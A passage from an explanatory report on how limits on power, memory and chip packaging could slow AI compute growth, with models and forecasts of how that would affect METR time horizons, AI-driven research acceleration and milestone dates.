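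The United States as a whole can probably supply enough electricity. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* puts the need of the country's AI data centers at 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, and 30 gigawatts is about 5 percent of American generating capacity. It will be harder to get power, buildings and equipment to particular places on time. Microsoft had the cash, but in October 2026 it cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering capacity, Fitzgerald reports.

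### Memory and chip packaging

An AI processor needs very fast memory next to it. Manufacturers stack the memory chips and then join the stacks to the processor on a shared base, a step called advanced packaging. A shortage of memory or packaging therefore limits the supply of finished AI chips even when factories can make enough processors.

Three companies dominate the world's memory supply. The investment bank Jefferies says tight supply has given them unprecedented power over prices, according to *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). The Taiwanese company TSMC does most of the advanced packaging. Better chips don't remove either limit, because builders also need more chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers and the performance of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year.

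Memory is especially important for running finished models. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to generate text with a fixed model grows by a factor of 3.4 each year. Demand for tokens seems to grow about tenfold a year, so the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples annually. The demand figure is uncertain because the token counts include small, cheap models as well as large ones. If it is roughly right, prices for the best models will rise, and developers will have to choose between serving customers and using the chips for research.

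*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in 2024 by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch, combined limits on power, chips, training data and communication between chips. It concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power and chips were the tightest limits. Such a run would be 400 times the size of Grok 4, which implies growth of 3.3 times a year from 2025 to 2030. Fivefold annual growth would make the largest run of 2030 more than 3,000 times the size of Grok 4. The estimate predates the recent jump in spending, but it also suggests that fivefold growth won't last until 2030.

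### If compute slows, how much does AI slow?

Whitfill and colleagues derived a simple answer to this for METR's time horizon (Y), the length of task that a model completes half the time. Here C is training compute, E is the compute used for experiments, and A is the multiplier from better algorithms, so effective compute is A × C.

They start by assuming that the horizon depends only on effective compute. If the relationship is a power law, Y is proportional to (A × C)^γ, which gives

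growth of Y = γ × (growth of A + growth of C).

Growth here is on a log scale, so twice the growth means twice as many doublings a year.

Better algorithms come from experiments, but new ideas get harder to find as the algorithms improve. Whitfill and colleagues express this as

growth of A = constant × E^λ / A^β,

where λ is how much extra experiments help and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose E grows steadily. If E^λ grows faster than A^β, the fraction rises and algorithms improve faster, until A^β catches up. If it grows more slowly, the opposite happens. Growth therefore settles where the two keep pace with each other:

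growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E.

If developers always split their compute between training and experiments in the same proportion, C and E both grow as fast as total research compute. Substituting into the first equation gives

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute.

The terms that multiply compute growth are constant, so halving the exponential growth rate of compute halves that of the time horizon. If compute grew 2.2-fold a year (the square root of 5) instead of fivefold, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven. If budgets stopped growing and compute rose only 1.5-fold a year, the horizon would double about every 28 months.

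Whitfill and colleagues infer that effective compute and time horizons are related by a power law, because both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. Their test on the Llama and Qwen models supports this, apart from some levelling off at the top.

One forecast estimated OpenAI's past research compute from its tax filings and Epoch's figures, and its future compute from OpenAI's own spending forecasts, as the press reported them in 2025. Those spending forecasts implied slower growth from about 2028. With that slowdown, an AI model would reach a one-month horizon at 50 percent success in 2033, instead of 2029 if compute kept growing as before. The delay is longer at 80 percent success, seven years, because the 80 percent horizon is shorter to begin with, so more of its doublings have to happen after the slowdown.

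These dates are somewhat out of date. OpenAI's reported compute plans have since risen, which would delay the slowdown or make it milder. Measured horizons have also grown faster than the old trend. In February 2026, METR estimated a 50 percent horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a very wide margin of error. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings away. Even at one doubling every seven months, a model would reach a one-month horizon in spring 2028, before slower compute growth had much effect. The same calculation for Opus 4.6's 80 percent horizon of 70 minutes gives spring 2030, so a slowdown is more likely to delay that milestone.

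### Could AI research speed itself up?

The halving result depends on the assumption that better algorithms require only experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without more chips. Forecasters who expect this think AI could add so much research labour that compute would matter less.

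In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add labour, L, to the formula. Research effort becomes E^(1−α) × L^α, where α is the weight on labour. This version can also show what would be needed for self-sustaining progress. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, and doubling the efficiency of its algorithms doubles the research labour those chips supply. L then rises in proportion to A, which makes

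growth of A = constant × A^(αλ) / A^β.

Progress is self-sustaining if α × λ/β is greater than 1, because each improvement then makes the next one come faster. If the ratio is less than 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas rises faster than the extra labour can offset, and growth fades.

Tadepalli's formula, described earlier, sets α at 0.55. Past progress gives a rough value for λ/β, the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Suppose experimental compute grew fivefold a year and research staff grew 1.5 times a year, which is a guess. The estimates of algorithmic progress in the previous section then give:

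| Yearly gain from algorithms | λ/β | α × λ/β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 times | 1.2 | 0.64 |
| 3.5 times | 1.3 | 0.73 |
| 6 times | 1.9 | 1.04 |

The first two estimates imply that progress on fixed chips would fade, and the third implies that it would slowly accelerate, so published numbers can support either conclusion.

There is real evidence that research sped up in 2026, but it doesn't show what AI could achieve on a fixed number of chips, because Anthropic's compute was growing throughout the period in which METR saw the company's progress speed up. OpenAI's agents still failed most research tasks of two to eight hours, and choosing good experiments probably requires the kind of judgement that models lacked when METR asked them to design evaluations.

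Research by AI could still offset much of a compute slowdown without becoming self-sustaining. For the middle row of the table, if compute growth halves while AI makes research labour grow fivefold a year, the time horizon would grow at about 86 percent of its former rate under the appendix's formula, instead of 50 percent. That figure is optimistic for the near future, because labour would grow that fast only if AI did most of the research, and the AI systems doing it would also need chips.

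### Has progress passed its steepest point?

Ge and colleagues argue that progress may level off soon, regardless of what happens to compute. METR's later estimates exceed the ceiling of their simplest S-curve, but their other model is harder to reject. It treats the time horizon as a basic ability multiplied by a gain from reasoning, each with its own S-curve. The curve for basic ability is steepest in November 2024, just after the first reasoning model appeared, and the curve for reasoning is steepest on 6 June 2026.

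This implies a testable prediction that the time horizon could only about double after June 2026, because by then reasoning would have reached half its ceiling and the basic ability would already have been levelling off. If the horizon had kept doubling about every four months, it would have reached that limit by late 2026.

METR can't check this directly, because its tasks don't give reliable horizons above 16 hours. But an S-curve's percentage growth rate starts to fall well before the curve's steepest point, where it is half the early rate. If the two-part curve were right, time horizons should therefore have taken longer to double in the first half of 2026. The available measures don't show this slowdown. The best score on Epoch's index rose steadily through that period, and METR's November update found some abilities still growing exponentially. The two-part curve therefore looks unlikely,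 at least for tasks that software can check.

Ge and colleagues also prove a more general result. If several technologies multiply together, and each follows its own S-curve, the total can keep rising rapidly until the last technology passes its steepest point, after which it flattens. Someone who extends the exponential trend is therefore assuming that researchers will keep finding new methods as good as reasoning was. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they didn't set out to make a rigorous forecast.

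### What forecasters expect

The best-known forecasts of late 2026 have central dates more than twenty years apart, but they are for different events.

| Forecast | What has to happen | Central date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI Futures Project, April 2026 | AI can do all the coding work of an AI company | about 2028 to 2030, depending on the author |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | one AI passes a Turing-style test, a language test and a school mathematics exam, and learns a video game | 2028 |
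| Metaculus, July 2026 | one AI passes a harder Turing test and expert exams, and assembles a model car | 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | most of its panel agree that AI beats 90 percent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters |

Metaculus is a website where the public makes forecasts, and superforecasters are people with unusually good records on past questions. The answers to the two Metaculus questions about general AI are four years apart because the question with the later answer requires a robot, and robots have improved much more slowly than chatbots.

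The institute's dates apply only if such AI arrives before 2100, which its panel considered 80 percent likely. If half of that 80 percent falls before 2050, the experts' probability for 2050 is about 40 percent, so their forecast is even more cautious than the date suggests. The dates also refer to when most panellists will agree that such AI exists, which could be years after it arrives.

Of the three forecasts, only the AI Futures Project's has a published model with compute as an explicit input. The model includes training compute, experiments and the labour that AI adds to research. The other two forecasts combine people's judgements, so we can't tell how much their dates depend on compute. A slowdown from 2028 would come too late to change the earliest dates much, but it would matter more for milestones in the early 2030s, such as the one in the second Metaculus question.

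A forecaster could, without contradiction, expect AI to take over coding in 2029 but not to meet the institute's standard until 2050, because software can check the answers in coding but not in many other professions. The AI Futures Project expects a shorter gap, because it thinks that once AI can do the coding, it will speed up AI research enough to reach the other abilities within a few years. Forecasters would still disagree about the length of this gap even if they all used the same definition.
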